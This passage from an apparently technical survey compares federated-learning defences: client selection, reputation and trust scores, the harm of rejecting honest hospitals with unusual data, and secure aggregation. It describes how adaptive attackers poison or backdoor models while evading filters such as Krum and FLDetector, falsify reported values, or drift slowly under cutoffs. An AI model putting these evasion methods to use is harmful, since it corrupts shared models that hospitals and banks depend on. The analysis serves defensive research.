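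The right rule for the committee depends on whether attackers are present. CMFL cannot detect this, so its operator must choose in advance between slower training and exposure to attack.

### Unusual labels and wrong labels

Filtering out high-loss clients can help or hurt, depending on why their loss is high. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026) compared the two cases on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, selecting ten of 100 clients per round.

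In the first case, 90 clients had balanced data and ten had correctly labelled examples from only two, four or seven of the ten classes. Excluding those ten clients made training level off sooner, but at a lower accuracy. The more classes the excluded clients had, the more their exclusion hurt. In the second case, 80 clients had systematically wrong labels, with examples of one class labelled as the next. Excluding those clients clearly improved the model.

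Training on a narrower set of clients can level off sooner because it converges to a different, worse model. This is consistent with the theorem, which measures progress towards the best model for all clients.

Tsai and colleagues propose a quality score, the accuracy of each client's model on the server's test data, rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The score fell as the share of wrong labels rose, but it also fell when clients had fewer classes, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Their selection rule favours quality over equal participation whenever the scores vary widely. They acknowledge that this may be the wrong choice when unusual but correct data causes the variation. They tested the score but report no training runs with the full selection rule.

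### Favouring high loss with safeguards

*Oort* (2020), the paper that introduced the Oort method, also describes limits on how much a high loss can gain a client. A client's utility is its number of examples times the root mean square of its losses, reduced if the client is slow. Three safeguards limit the influence of corrupted clients:

- The server caps each utility, for example at a value that 95% of clients don't exceed.
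- It draws clients at random from those with high utility, instead of always taking the highest.
- It stops choosing a client for its utility once it has selected that client more than ten times.

In a test with 14,477 clients and an image classifier, Oort trained better than random selection at every level of label corruption tested. Labels were replaced with random wrong ones, either on some clients or on part of every client's data. The clients still trained normally and reported their true losses, so this is evidence about unreliable clients, not about attackers who make up updates.

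The limit of ten selections per client also works only with a large population. If ten of 100 clients trained per round, every client would reach the limit within about 110 rounds. This may help explain why Wilhelm and colleagues found that Oort chose noisy clients especially often in a federation of 30 clients.

The same experiments measured the drawbacks of having clients participate evenly. The system can combine a client's utility with a fairness value, which is higher for clients that have trained less.

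| Selection | Hours to target accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.3 | 57.3% |
| Utility only | 5.8 | 64.2% |
| Half utility, half fairness | 13.1 | 59.7% |
| Fairness only | 30.1 | 57.2% |

Part of the time Oort saves comes from choosing faster devices. Spreading participation evenly across clients lowered accuracy in Oort's tests but raised it in those by Tsai and colleagues, because the alternatives differed. Oort's utility score concentrates training on clients the model serves badly, whereas the alternative Tsai and colleagues tested left such clients out.

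### FPP: reputation, high loss and rollback

FPP, from Assumpcao and Villas's *Fast, Private, and Protected*, is the most direct attempt to get both speed and protection. It combines high-loss client selection and the rollback described earlier with a reputation score that determines how likely the server is to poll each client. Every client starts with a reputation of 1. After each round, the server multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in it by 0.85 if the round triggered a rollback, or by 1.2 otherwise, up to a maximum of 1.

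In the tests with 12 clients and one attacker, the trimmed mean did as well as FPP, the median reached only about 60% accuracy, and Power-of-Choice collapsed. The attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, while honest clients stayed at 0.85 or higher. If every honest client had a reputation of 1, a server polling nine of the 12 clients would include this attacker in about 7% of rounds, compared with 75% at the start. However, reaching 0.05 takes at least 18 penalties, and the server discards a round of training for each one.

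The rule penalises every client in a bad round because the server can't identify which one caused the damage. Given the two multipliers, a client's reputation tends to fall if more than about 53% of its rounds are bad. At the start of the 12-client test, six clients trained per round, so an honest client selected for a round had a 5/11 (45%) chance of training alongside the attacker, just under the 53% threshold.

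A larger share of attackers would be much harder to handle. With 20 of 100 clients malicious and ten selected at random per round, an honest client would train alongside at least one attacker in 88% of its rounds. If every such round went bad, an honest client's reputation would be about 0.30 after ten rounds of training, compared with 0.20 for an attacker. The server would also discard about nine in ten rounds at first.

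Assumpcao and Villas didn't test speed and protection together. With 12 honest clients, FPP was only slightly faster than FedAvg, because half of the clients trained in every round anyway. It was clearly faster only in a separate run with 345 clients, none of them malicious.

The two goals could also conflict within FPP. A client with flipped labels truthfully reports a high loss, so once the server has polled it, FPP's preference for high loss makes it more likely to be chosen for training. The damage may be too small to trigger the rollback, since label flipping can ruin the model's performance on one class while barely lowering overall accuracy, as Tolpegin and colleagues found. Gradual damage can also build up because the server compares each model with the last approved one. If the loss rose by 20% per round, it would double in four rounds without triggering a rollback.

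## Honest clients with unusual data who are mistaken for attackers

A filter can let malicious clients through or reject honest ones. Its true positive rate is the share of malicious clients it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest clients it flags. In the earlier ten-client example, a fixed cutoff of 0.5 dropped both poisoned clients and one of the eight honest ones, giving a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 12.5%.

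### Why most of the flagged clients can be honest

Suppose a federation has 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious (2%), and a filter removes 90% of malicious clients and 10% of honest ones. It removes 18 malicious clients and 98 honest ones, so 84% of the clients it removes are honest. This happens because honest clients outnumber malicious ones 49 to 1.

If b is the malicious share of clients, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then the honest share of the removed clients is

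(1 − b) · FPR / [(1 − b) · FPR + b · TPR]

For the same filter, this gives:

| Malicious share of clients | Honest share of those removed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 2% | 84% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 31% |

With 2% of clients malicious, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.8% before even half of the removed clients were malicious.

Many filters flag a large share of honest clients when clients' data differs. *FedSurrogate* (2026), which proposes a defence against backdoors, reports false positive rates above 31% for an earlier method called FedGrad, above 48% for FLAME and above 87% for Snowball, all on non-IID data. At FLAME's rate, if 2% of clients were malicious and it caught them all, 96% of the clients it removed would still be honest. Against Neurotoxin, a stealthy backdoor attack, FedGrad flagged 1% of the attackers and at least 98% of the honest clients. A very low false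 positive rate isn't enough on its own. In tests by Bouchiha and Blanc, a defence called DeepSight had a false positive rate of zero because it flagged no clients at all.

The harm depends on which honest clients the filter removes. If its mistakes were random, the filter in the example above would remove a different 98 of the 980 honest updates each round, with little harm to the model. But a filter that looks for outliers tends to reject the same clients repeatedly, because their data stays unusual. *SpectralKrum* (2025) gives the example of a hospital whose scans reflect the patients of its region.

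### Who bears the cost

Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, and two of 100 hospitals treat nearly all of them. A filter that drops those two hospitals in every round has a false positive rate of about 2%, yet the model learns almost nothing about the disease. If the model's accuracy on these patients falls from 80% to 40%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. CMFL's committee had a similar effect when it accepted only the most similar updates, because many clients never contributed.

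*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* measured the harm to honest clients on real medical data, in federations where the server guarded against one attacker but there was none. In one, four hospitals trained a heart disease model. The smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, sent the updates farthest from the others, and the median and similar rules gave it only 49% to 66% of the influence it would have in an equal average. When the median also weighted hospitals by size, the Swiss hospital's influence fell to zero. Compared with FedAvg, average accuracy hardly changed (73.8% instead of 74.3%), but the lowest accuracy at any hospital fell from 63.0% to 58.8%.

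Large clients can lose influence too. In a federation of six centres that classify skin lesions, the larger centres tended to send more distant updates. Taking the median cut the influence of the largest centre, which held 53% of the images, to 48% of an equal share. Accuracy averaged over the lesion types fell from 49.6% to 44.3%.

Accuracy can fall much more for a rejected hospital's own patients. When a hospital took no part in training, the model's accuracy on its patients was up to 34 points lower for heart disease and up to 42 points lower for skin lesions, depending on the hospital and the rule. Rejecting a hospital that really is malicious also loses its honest data. When the largest skin centre attacked, accuracy under the median and three similar rules fell 7.5 to 10.4 points because that data was missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack itself.

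### The Honest Score scheme

*Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a score to counter label flipping when clients hold different classes. An attacker that relabels 5s as 8s still sends correct information about the other digits, so its update can pass for that of an honest client with unusual data. The scheme therefore tests models one class at a time.

1. The server collects a clean validation set with equal numbers of examples from each class.
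2. It measures the accuracy of each client's model on every class.
3. It measures the global model's accuracy on every class and sets that class's risk to 1 minus the accuracy.
4. It multiplies each client's accuracy on a class by the risk of that class and adds up the products.
5. It keeps a fixed share of the clients, those with the highest totals, and averages their updates.

In an example from the paper, the global model's accuracy on three classes is 24%, 55% and 57%, so the risks are 0.76, 0.45 and 0.43. Clients A and B below come from that example. Client C, an honest client that holds mostly class 3, is not in the paper's example.

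| Client | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Average accuracy | Honest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 82% | 65% | 73% | 1.19 |
| B | 41% | 80% | 97% | 73% | 1.09 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 95% | 58% | 0.89 |

Average accuracy can't distinguish A from B. The honest score ranks B lower because B is weak on class 1, where the global model is also weak and an attack is therefore most likely. But it ranks C lowest, even though C isn't an attacker.

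Li and colleagues tested the scheme with 20 clients, five of which relabelled 5s as 8s. Each client drew 90% of its data from its own favoured digits. The table gives accuracy after 100 rounds.

| Rule | All digits | 5 (attacked) | 8 (the false label) | 9 (not involved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 65.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 65.7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | 67.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
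| FLTrust | 72.5% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Honest Score | 88.3% | 66% | 87% | 88% |

Three of the rules failed completely on the 9s, even with no attackers. Li and colleagues explain that these rules favour some clients' updates, so the model fails to learn classes held mainly by other clients. On Fashion-MNIST, the Honest Score scheme had a smaller lead, with 75.6% accuracy compared with 68.6% for the next best rule. With 35% of clients malicious and slightly less skewed data, it kept 74.6% accuracy on the attacked class, while no other rule exceeded 24%.

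These results depend on generous assumptions. The server knows the share of malicious clients, and its validation set is 5% the size of the training data, which for the digits is as many images as one client holds. The scheme also assumes clients have similarly varied data, so it doesn't cover client C. All the tests on uneven data included attackers, so they don't show which honest clients the scheme would drop without attackers. It would have to drop some, because it always keeps a fixed share of clients.

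The risk weights also penalise an attack heavily only after it has damaged the global model. If the global model correctly classifies 95% of 5s, the risk for that class is 0.05, and a client whose model misclassifies every 5 loses less than 0.05 from its score. In one Fashion-MNIST run, the damage was brief because the average included the attackers' updates only twice.

### KeTS: comparing clients with their own past

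Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, avoid comparing clients with one another. They expect an honest client's updates to stay consistent from round to round because its data stays the same, while an attacker that optimises its update against the defence changes direction erratically. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. Let S be the cosine similarity between the client's latest update and its previous one. The server then computes

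penalty = (1 − S) + ‖latest update − previous update‖

new trust = old trust − 0.1 · penalty

If S is negative, the trust score immediately drops to zero, its minimum, and the client is permanently removed from the federation.

The server then splits the clients by the density of their trust scores. It places a small bell curve over each score, adds up the curves and looks for valleys in the total. It averages only the updates from clients that score above the last valley, the one at the highest score. Suppose six clients have scores of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10. If the curves are narrow enough to leave a valley between 0.80 and 0.93, the server keeps the top three and drops the two near 0.80 along with the one at 0.10. Wider curves would merge the top five into one group.

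Trust can only fall, so small penalties add up. A client with a similarity of 0.9 and a distance of 0.3 loses 0.04 per round and is excluded after 25 rounds. A client that trains in all 50 rounds of the image tests must lose less than 0.02 per round on average to avoid exclusion. Honest clients' trust stayed near 1 on average in the tests, and without an attack KeTS was at most 1.1 points less accurate than FedAvg on four datasets. However, these are averages, and Gangwal and colleagues don't report false positive rates for clients with unusual data.

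They also tested how defences cope with increasingly uneven data. They used handwritten digits, with 20% of 100 clients running the Min-Max attack, which pushes malicious updates as far from the honest average as possible without making them more distant than honest updates are from one another. They published the results as curves:

- Krum, the median and the trimmed mean became less accurate as the data became more uneven.
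- FLTrust stayed roughly level, but below KeTS. The paper's introduction calls it vulnerable on very uneven data, but the curve shows a steady shortfall.
- KeTS stayed stable and performed best.

FLTrust could match KeTS if the server had more than 2,000 examples of its own, over three times as many as a client held. Gangwal and colleagues consider a server dataset of that size infeasible.

KeTS ignores how unusual an update is, which protects honest outliers but also any attacker that behaves consistently. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy fell to 60.5% under label flipping and 30.0% under sign flipping, while the median kept 69.2% and 59.5%. An extended version, which also drops clients whose updates differ too much from the previous global update, reached 72.2% and 73.2%. But this step again compares clients with the majority, so it could bring back the false positives that KeTS was designed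 to avoid. The extension was tested on more evenly distributed data than the main Fashion-MNIST experiments, so the test provides little evidence about that risk.

An honest client's data can also change. KeTS removed attackers that switched to sending honest updates, because the direction of their updates changed abruptly. A phone whose owner fixes a faulty camera, or a hospital that opens a new ward, might produce a similar change and be removed permanently.

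Some systems without attackers also remove clients permanently. In *Welfare and Fairness Dynamics in Federated Learning*, Travadi, Peng and colleagues (2023) keep only clients whose benefit from the federation covers their costs, and never readmit the others. They measure the benefit by how much the shared model improves on the client's own data. A client that the model serves badly may therefore be removed first, which makes the model even less likely to improve on that client's data. Travadi and colleagues acknowledge that maximising total profit can conflict with fair selection.

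### Participation floors and Fairis

Instead of removing clients, a server can set a participation floor, which guarantees every client a minimum weight or a minimum number of turns to train. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, propose such a rule for banks that train a model together. Their attacker keeps the model accurate but makes it treat two groups of people differently, so accuracy tests may not catch it. The score F_k measures the difference. If a model approves 80% of the men who would repay a loan but only 50% of such women, F_k is 0.3. The server gives each client the weight

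(η − F_k) / Σ (η − F_j)

where η is slightly above 1, so that no client's weight reaches zero. The attacker is no exception, and its weight depends on how fair the honest clients are. With three clients and η = 1.01:

| Honest clients' scores | Attacker's score | Attacker's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 38% |

The case in the second row occurred with real data. Trivedi and colleagues trained three clients, one of them malicious, on credit records from Taiwan and on Adult, a dataset for predicting income. They varied how strongly the attacker's training rewarded unequal treatment. An equal share for each client would be 33.3%.

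| Attack strength | Attacker's weight, Taiwan | Attacker's weight, Adult |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| 0.5 | 19.8% | 33.5% |
| 1 | 15.2% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 18.3% |

On the Adult dataset, the honest clients' own models were so unfair that a moderately unfair attacker scored better than average and got slightly more than an equal share of the weight. In most of these runs, though, an accuracy test could have caught the attacker, because its accuracy differed by about 20 points from that of a run without an attack. On the Taiwan dataset, the same scoring rule cut the weight of an attacker whose accuracy differed by less than 1 point.

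An earlier method, FairFed, compares each client with the average, which lets it adapt to an unfair population. But an attacker can then train its model to match the average. FairFed also sets no minimum weight, and on the Taiwan data it cut one client's weight to exactly zero. That client was the attacker, but the rule could do the same to an honest client.

A higher floor protects honest clients more, but it also gives attackers more weight. With three clients and η = 1.01, the smallest possible weight is 0.5%, which is little help to an honest client with a bad score. With η = 1.32, it is 10.8% for honest and malicious clients alike. Fairis also depends on clients reporting their scores honestly. In the first row of the example above, an attacker that falsely reported a score of 0 would raise its weight from 11% to 38%. Trivedi and colleagues do not solve this problem, but they do limit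 the length of updates, as any soft weighting must.

Guaranteeing every client a minimum number of turns involves the same trade-off. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, ten clients train per round, and the server guarantees everyone one turn every 20 rounds. The guarantee fills five of the ten places in each round, and on average one of those five goes to a malicious client, even if the scores identify every attacker correctly. Choosing all ten clients at random would admit two malicious clients on average.

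### Grouping similar clients

A server can also judge unusual clients against others like them, but this works only if honest minorities and attackers form separate groups. In a test by Li and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, a projection of the updates onto three dimensions clearly separated label flippers from honest clients when the data was IID. With non-IID data, honest clients were also far from one another, and the groups no longer showed who was malicious. If the server accepted every group of three or more similar clients to protect honest minorities, it would also accept an attacker's three matching fake clients.

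In bucketing, the server puts clients into random groups, averages the updates within each group and applies the median or a similar rule to the averages, so an unusual honest update stands out less. However, *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* points out that there must be more than twice as many groups as attackers. Six hospitals in pairs make three groups, which is enough for one attacker but not two, while four hospitals in pairs make only two groups, too few for even one attacker. An attacker also spoils the average of its own group, so an honest hospital paired with it loses its influence for that round.

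Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours, as Bouchiha and Blanc do, has a similar effect without fixed groups. In their tests, moving from IID to non-IID data barely affected methods that used this averaging. An attacker can exploit it by sending an update close enough to honest ones to be included in their averages.

### Checking updates class by class

*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines class information with fairness. It studies q-fair federated learning, which gives more influence to clients that the model serves badly. In the version tested, each client multiplies its update by its loss, so a client with a loss of 3 sends an update three times as long as it otherwise would. A filter that rejects long updates therefore removes the clients that the method is meant to help.

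FUSE uses 20 trusted examples per class to work out the update that each class alone would produce. An honest client's update should be roughly a mixture of these updates, with no negative amounts. Suppose class 1 alone gives (1, 0) and class 2 alone gives (0, 1). Most clients hold mainly class 1 and send about (0.9, 0.1). A client that holds only class 2 sends (0, 1), which is far from the others but still a valid mixture. An attacker's update of (−0.9, −0.1) is not a valid mixture because it would need negative amounts of both classes. The server first removes updates whose total amount is implausibly large and then those that fit worst as mixtures, up to a preset number.

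The tests added four malicious clients to ten honest ones in each round and used seven attacks. The table compares FUSE with H-nobs, a filter based on length. Among honest updates, the table counts only the 20% with the highest loss.

| Dataset | High-loss honest updates rejected, H-nobs | High-loss honest updates rejected, FUSE | Malicious updates rejected, H-nobs | Malicious updates rejected, FUSE |
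|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 63.3% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 35.7% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 96.1% |
| Letters and digits | 24.0% | 0.0% | 66.1% | 99.8% |
| News articles | 22.2% | 9.7% | 68.6% | 85.7% |

FUSE's errors on the news articles all came from one attack, ALIE, which hides malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones. FUSE rejected none of the malicious updates but still made its preset four rejections, so all of them fell on honest clients, including 68% of the high-loss updates. The preset number also matters without such an attack. On handwritten digits, the server's setting stayed at four attackers while the true number fell from four to zero. Accuracy held up, but in the worst case the filter kept only 61% of the honest clients' fairness weight, down from 84%.

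An attacker can also send a valid mixture of a plausible size, which FUSE cannot distinguish from an honest client with lopsided data. Sun and colleagues built such an attack, and it cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%. The theory also assumes that a class looks the same at every client. A hospital whose scanner makes a disease look different might send updates that fit no mixture of the server's examples, and FUSE could reject the hospital as an attacker.

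## Attackers who adapt to the score

Attackers can target any score once they know how the server computes it, as Sun and colleagues showed with their attack on FUSE. They often will know, because clients paid according to their scores have good reason to demand the formula, and Lesaignoux and colleagues publish their cutoff.

An attacker who knows the rule sends the most harmful update that will pass. In the earlier example of nine honest clients and one attacker sending −20, suppose the server drops every update more than 2 away from the median, which is 1.0. If the attacker sends −0.9 instead, its update passes and the average is 0.81 rather than 1.0. With four such attackers and six honest clients, the average is 0.24. In a test that used only −20, the rule would appear to remove all the harm.

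### When harmful updates are not outliers

Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all rely on harmful updates lying far from honest ones. In *Bypassing Krum*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) optimised a backdoor attack against Krum's score. The attack succeeded on 100% of marked images under Krum and 99.7% under Multi-Krum, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% and 93%, respectively.

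Malicious updates are harder to detect when data is uneven across clients. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) tested the trimmed mean on very uneven Fashion-MNIST data with 20% of clients malicious. Accuracy was 86% without an attack, 59% under an attack that always pushes against the average honest update, and 51% under a stronger attack that computes a new update each round.

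Comparing clients with their own past updates does not solve the problem of attackers who adapt. The FLDetector defence predicts each client's next update from its previous one and from recent changes in the global model, and treats a large gap between the predicted and actual updates as suspicious. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, it classified every client correctly when the attackers ignored its score. Khan and colleagues then tested attackers that knew how FLDetector makes its predictions and stayed close to them. The table shows the results when 20% of clients were malicious and clients took either one training step per round or, as in FedAvg, several.

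| Dataset | Attackers missed, one step | Honest clients flagged, one step | Attackers missed, FedAvg | Honest clients flagged, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With one step per round on the digits, FLDetector removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones. This raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%, so the federation would have been safer without the defence. On FEMNIST, FLDetector missed every attacker even before they adapted.

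Combining defences can help. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a backdoor attacker with full information needed to control between one and four of 20 clients to defeat each defence used alone on uneven data. Three combinations withstood such attackers even when they controlled eight of the 20 clients.

### When good test performance hides a bad client

Validation and contribution scores rely on the assumption that a client whose model performs well is not malicious. Backdoors break this assumption, and in Bouchiha and Blanc's test, ranking clients by validation performance caught only about half of the malicious updates.

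Clients can also inflate their contribution scores without contributing more. In *ACE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed that clients with poor data could do this under five contribution methods without lowering the model's accuracy, and that six countermeasures were inadequate. Those attackers wanted a larger share of the payment, but an inflated score could also get a client selected more often under a rule like VARS-FL's, which favours clients that have recently been useful.

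### When harm builds up slowly

A filter that scores each round separately can miss harm that is not visible within a single round. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) made malicious updates push in the same direction throughout training. The attack defeated eight defences on five datasets without any knowledge of the defence or of honest clients' data.

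Small pushes move the model much further when they all go in the same direction. If a filter lets through a push of 0.02 per round, 500 pushes in the same direction add up to 10, while 500 in random directions typically add up to about 0.45. Honest training would reverse some of the drift, but no single round would look alarming. KeTS is especially open to this tactic. Reputation scores cover a longer history, but Wan and colleagues warned that an attacker can first earn trust and then abuse it.

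The provider running the server may not notice the damage from an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% when attacked. The provider has no model trained without the attack to compare it with, and may assume the lower accuracy is the best the model can do.

### When clients report their own scores

Power-of-Choice, FedFiTS and FPP all rely on numbers that clients calculate themselves. In FPP, a false report can trigger a rollback, but Assumpcao and Villas penalise only the clients that trained in the previous round, so a client that lied but didn't train keeps its full reputation.

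The tests of Power-of-Choice and FPP don't show how much such lies would reduce accuracy. There is better evidence on another value the server may have to take on trust, the quality of a client's radio connection. It comes from a study that also casts doubt on how dangerous attackers are.

### Attackers have to be selected first

Many tests let malicious clients train in every round. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, earlier research on untargeted attacks typically used 50 to 100 clients, 20% to 50% of them malicious, and selected every client in each round. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) also has every client train by default, but its detection method still worked in a test with random selection. The attack on Krum had three malicious clients among the ten in each attacked round.

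Assuming that malicious clients participate in every round exaggerates the threat most when there are few of them. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, a single malicious client trains in about 50 of 500 rounds. In a test with guaranteed participation, it trains in all 500. With 20 malicious clients, random selection includes at least one in about 90% of rounds, so guaranteeing their participation exaggerates the threat much less.

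Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning Revisited*, tested a stealthy targeted attack on federated learning among wireless devices. They used three datasets and several robust aggregation rules as defences. The attack was most successful when the attacker was certain to take part in every round. When the server instead selected clients by the quality of their radio connection, the success rate fell below 10%.

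This protection works only if attackers can't influence the selection. Lyu and colleagues also showed that attackers can falsify the signal measurements, either to get an accomplice selected or to shut out an honest client. With this attack, which they call AirTrojan, the poisoning worked about as well as it did with guaranteed participation. Any selection rule that relies on values the server can't check probably has the same weakness, which random selection avoids because it uses no such values.

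### Sampling helpful clients more often

A server can also use scores to select helpful clients more often, instead of trying to remove every harmful one. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) describes such a defence against an attacker who controls part of the network and wants the model to fail on one class of data. The attacker blocks updates from clients that hold examples of that class.

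An attacker can use the same score as the server to find the clients that most improve the model on a class. Each measures how much the loss on the class falls in a round and credits the fall to the clients that took part. If either can see individual updates, it can credit each client separately. A client's score is its average credit over several rounds. In tests on short articles, blocking five of the 15 clients that held the class cut accuracy on it from 53% to 6%, even though the attacker saw only the global models. Blocking five clients at random had almost no effect.

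The server defends the model by doubling the selection probability of the clients with the highest scores and lowering everyone else's. If it does this for 15 of 60 clients, they fill half of the places on average instead of a quarter.

The table shows accuracy on the attacked class when the attacker can read all the traffic. The attacker blocked ten of the 15 clients holding the class in the digits test and five in the other tests. In the combined attack, an equal number of malicious clients also sent enlarged updates trained on wrong labels.

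| Attack and defence | Digits, class 0 | Clothing, class 0 | Articles, class 0 | Articles, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 47% | 54% | 87% |
| Blocking, no defence | 50% | 36% | 10% | 17% |
| Blocking, helpful clients sampled more | 71% | 62% | 82% | 96% |
| Blocking and poisoning, no defence | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocking and poisoning, norm-bounding only | 6% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
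| Blocking and poisoning, helpful clients sampled more | 3% | 19% | 1% | 3% |
| Blocking and poisoning, both defences | 35% | 58% | 77% | 94% |

When the attacker only blocked clients, the defence often gave better results than random selection did with no attack, because few clients held the class and the server now received their updates more often. It failed against enlarged updates unless the server also limited their length. Recovery was smallest on the digits, where the attacker blocked the largest share of clients.

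The server has to know which class to protect and needs its own examples of that class. Overall accuracy gives little warning, since it fell only from 96% to 91% when accuracy on articles of class 1 fell from 87% to 17%. Severi and colleagues didn't test poisoning clients that first behave helpfully to get selected more often, though an attacker who knew this score would probably begin that way.

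### StratFL: the server and the attacker as players

*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) builds the attacker's reaction into the defence by modelling training as a repeated game in which neither player sees the other's move.

- **The server** gives each client a trust value s_k between 0 and 1 and averages the clients' models in proportion to these values. It wants a low loss on its own validation set.
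- **The attacker** controls some of the clients and chooses a strength a between 0 and 1. Its clients multiply their honest gradient by 1 − 2a, so they train honestly at a = 0, return the model unchanged at a = 0.5 and fully reverse the gradient at a = 1.

The attacker wants to do damage without losing the server's trust, so its payoff is

loss of the global model − λ · Σ (1 − s_k)

The sum runs over its own clients, and λ sets how much it cares about staying hidden. Suppose it controls two clients and compares a mild attack with a strong one:

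| Attack | Loss of the global model | Trust in each of its clients | Payoff if λ = 1 | Payoff if λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Strong | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Attackers prefer the mild attack if they are worried about detection, and the strong attack otherwise. All the experiments set λ to 1, so they don't show how well the defence works against attackers who care less about detection than this setting assumes.

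Each player estimates the other's behaviour from losses over the last five rounds. The server lowers its trust in a client if the client's model doesn't have a loss at least 1% lower than the previous global model's. The printed formula has this backwards. If the previous loss was 2.0, it gives a client with a loss of 1.0 a 73% probability of being malicious and a client with a loss of 3.0 only 27%, so the server must reverse the result for the method to work. Twarakavi and Nadendla write that only a compromised client can miss the 1% target, but the FedGreed tests showed that honest clients with only a few classes can also do badly on the server's data.

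The tests used ten clients, all training in each of 50 rounds, with between one and nine of them malicious. On handwritten digits, the median and the trimmed mean fell to 10% accuracy when half the clients were malicious, while StratFL stayed above 99% until 70% were. StratFL's accuracy declined with 80% malicious clients and fell to 10% with 90%. On CIFAR-10, every method lost accuracy with more attackers, and StratFL lost the least when up to half the clients were malicious. FLTrust did better than StratFL when most clients were malicious. The paper dismisses FLTrust because it requires the server to train on its own data. But StratFL's server holds 1,000 validation images from the same dataset as the clients' images, ten times as many as FLTrust used in its original tests.

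That validation set may explain much of StratFL's success. Zeno and FedGreed also withstood malicious majorities by testing updates on the server's data, without using a game, and Twarakavi and Nadendla don't test their validation score on its own. The clients' data was also split at random, so no honest client looked unusual.

StratFL is meant to stop attackers who attack only occasionally, but the simulated attacker settled on a constant strength once the server's trust values had stabilised, within about ten rounds. The tests therefore don't cover a trusted client that suddenly attacks. The server's estimates were least accurate with only one attacker, which is the most plausible case in a federation of hospitals.

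### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs an attacker who knows how clients are scored and designs updates to pass. The attacker should also be able to falsify any value that clients report. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. Such tests can be misleading, as FLDetector went from perfect detection on the digits to missing every attacker.

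The test should cover several shares of malicious clients, starting with none, because a defence can do harm even without an attack, as Krum did in tests by Cao and colleagues. Small shares are the most realistic for large systems, and large shares show where the defence fails. The server should select clients as it would in practice, since guaranteed participation can make a weak attack look strong.

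The share of malicious clients at which a method fails depends on the attack. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from about 300,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round. An attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. At 1%, about 40% of rounds would still include an attacker, so the attack can't have failed only because random selection left attackers out. With the enormous updates that Shejwalkar and colleagues used, a single malicious client was enough to ruin a plain average.

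Tests should also use data that is uneven across clients and not too easy to learn. About half of the 50 papers used IID data, and about 30% tested only on handwritten digits. With 20% of clients malicious, the same attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by less than 1% on the digits and by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10.

The way researchers create uneven data also affects the results. One common method gives every client the same amount of data and produces groups of clients with nearly identical data. Another varies both the amount of data and the number of classes. On Fashion-MNIST without an attack, the trimmed mean reached similar accuracy with both methods (84% and 86%). Under the same attack, its accuracy fell to 75% with the first method and 59% with the second.

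An average can also hide which clients lose the most accuracy. Only 4% of the surveyed papers reported accuracy for individual clients. Khan and colleagues did so on FEMNIST, where an attack cut the global model's accuracy from 82% to 66% and left most clients below 66%.

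## Scoring clients without reading their updates

Most scores require the server to read every client's update, and an update can reveal the data behind it. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack that recovers high-quality training images from a single update, even after the client has taken 15,000 training steps. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. FedAvg needs only that sum, but Krum, FLTrust, Zeno and the Shapley value need individual updates or models. Secure aggregation also protects attackers, who can submit any parameters without the server seeing them, as *SAFELearning* (2021) points out.

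### How random masks hide an update

In SecAgg, the standard protocol, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. *DisAgg* (2026) gives the general formula. As a small example, suppose clients A, B and C train a one-parameter model. A and B share the mask 50, A and C share −30, and B and C share 15.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
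|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +50 − 30 | 20.9 |
| B | 1.1 | −50 + 15 | −33.9 |
| C | −20 | +30 − 15 | −5.0 |
| Sum | −18.0 | 0 | −18.0 |

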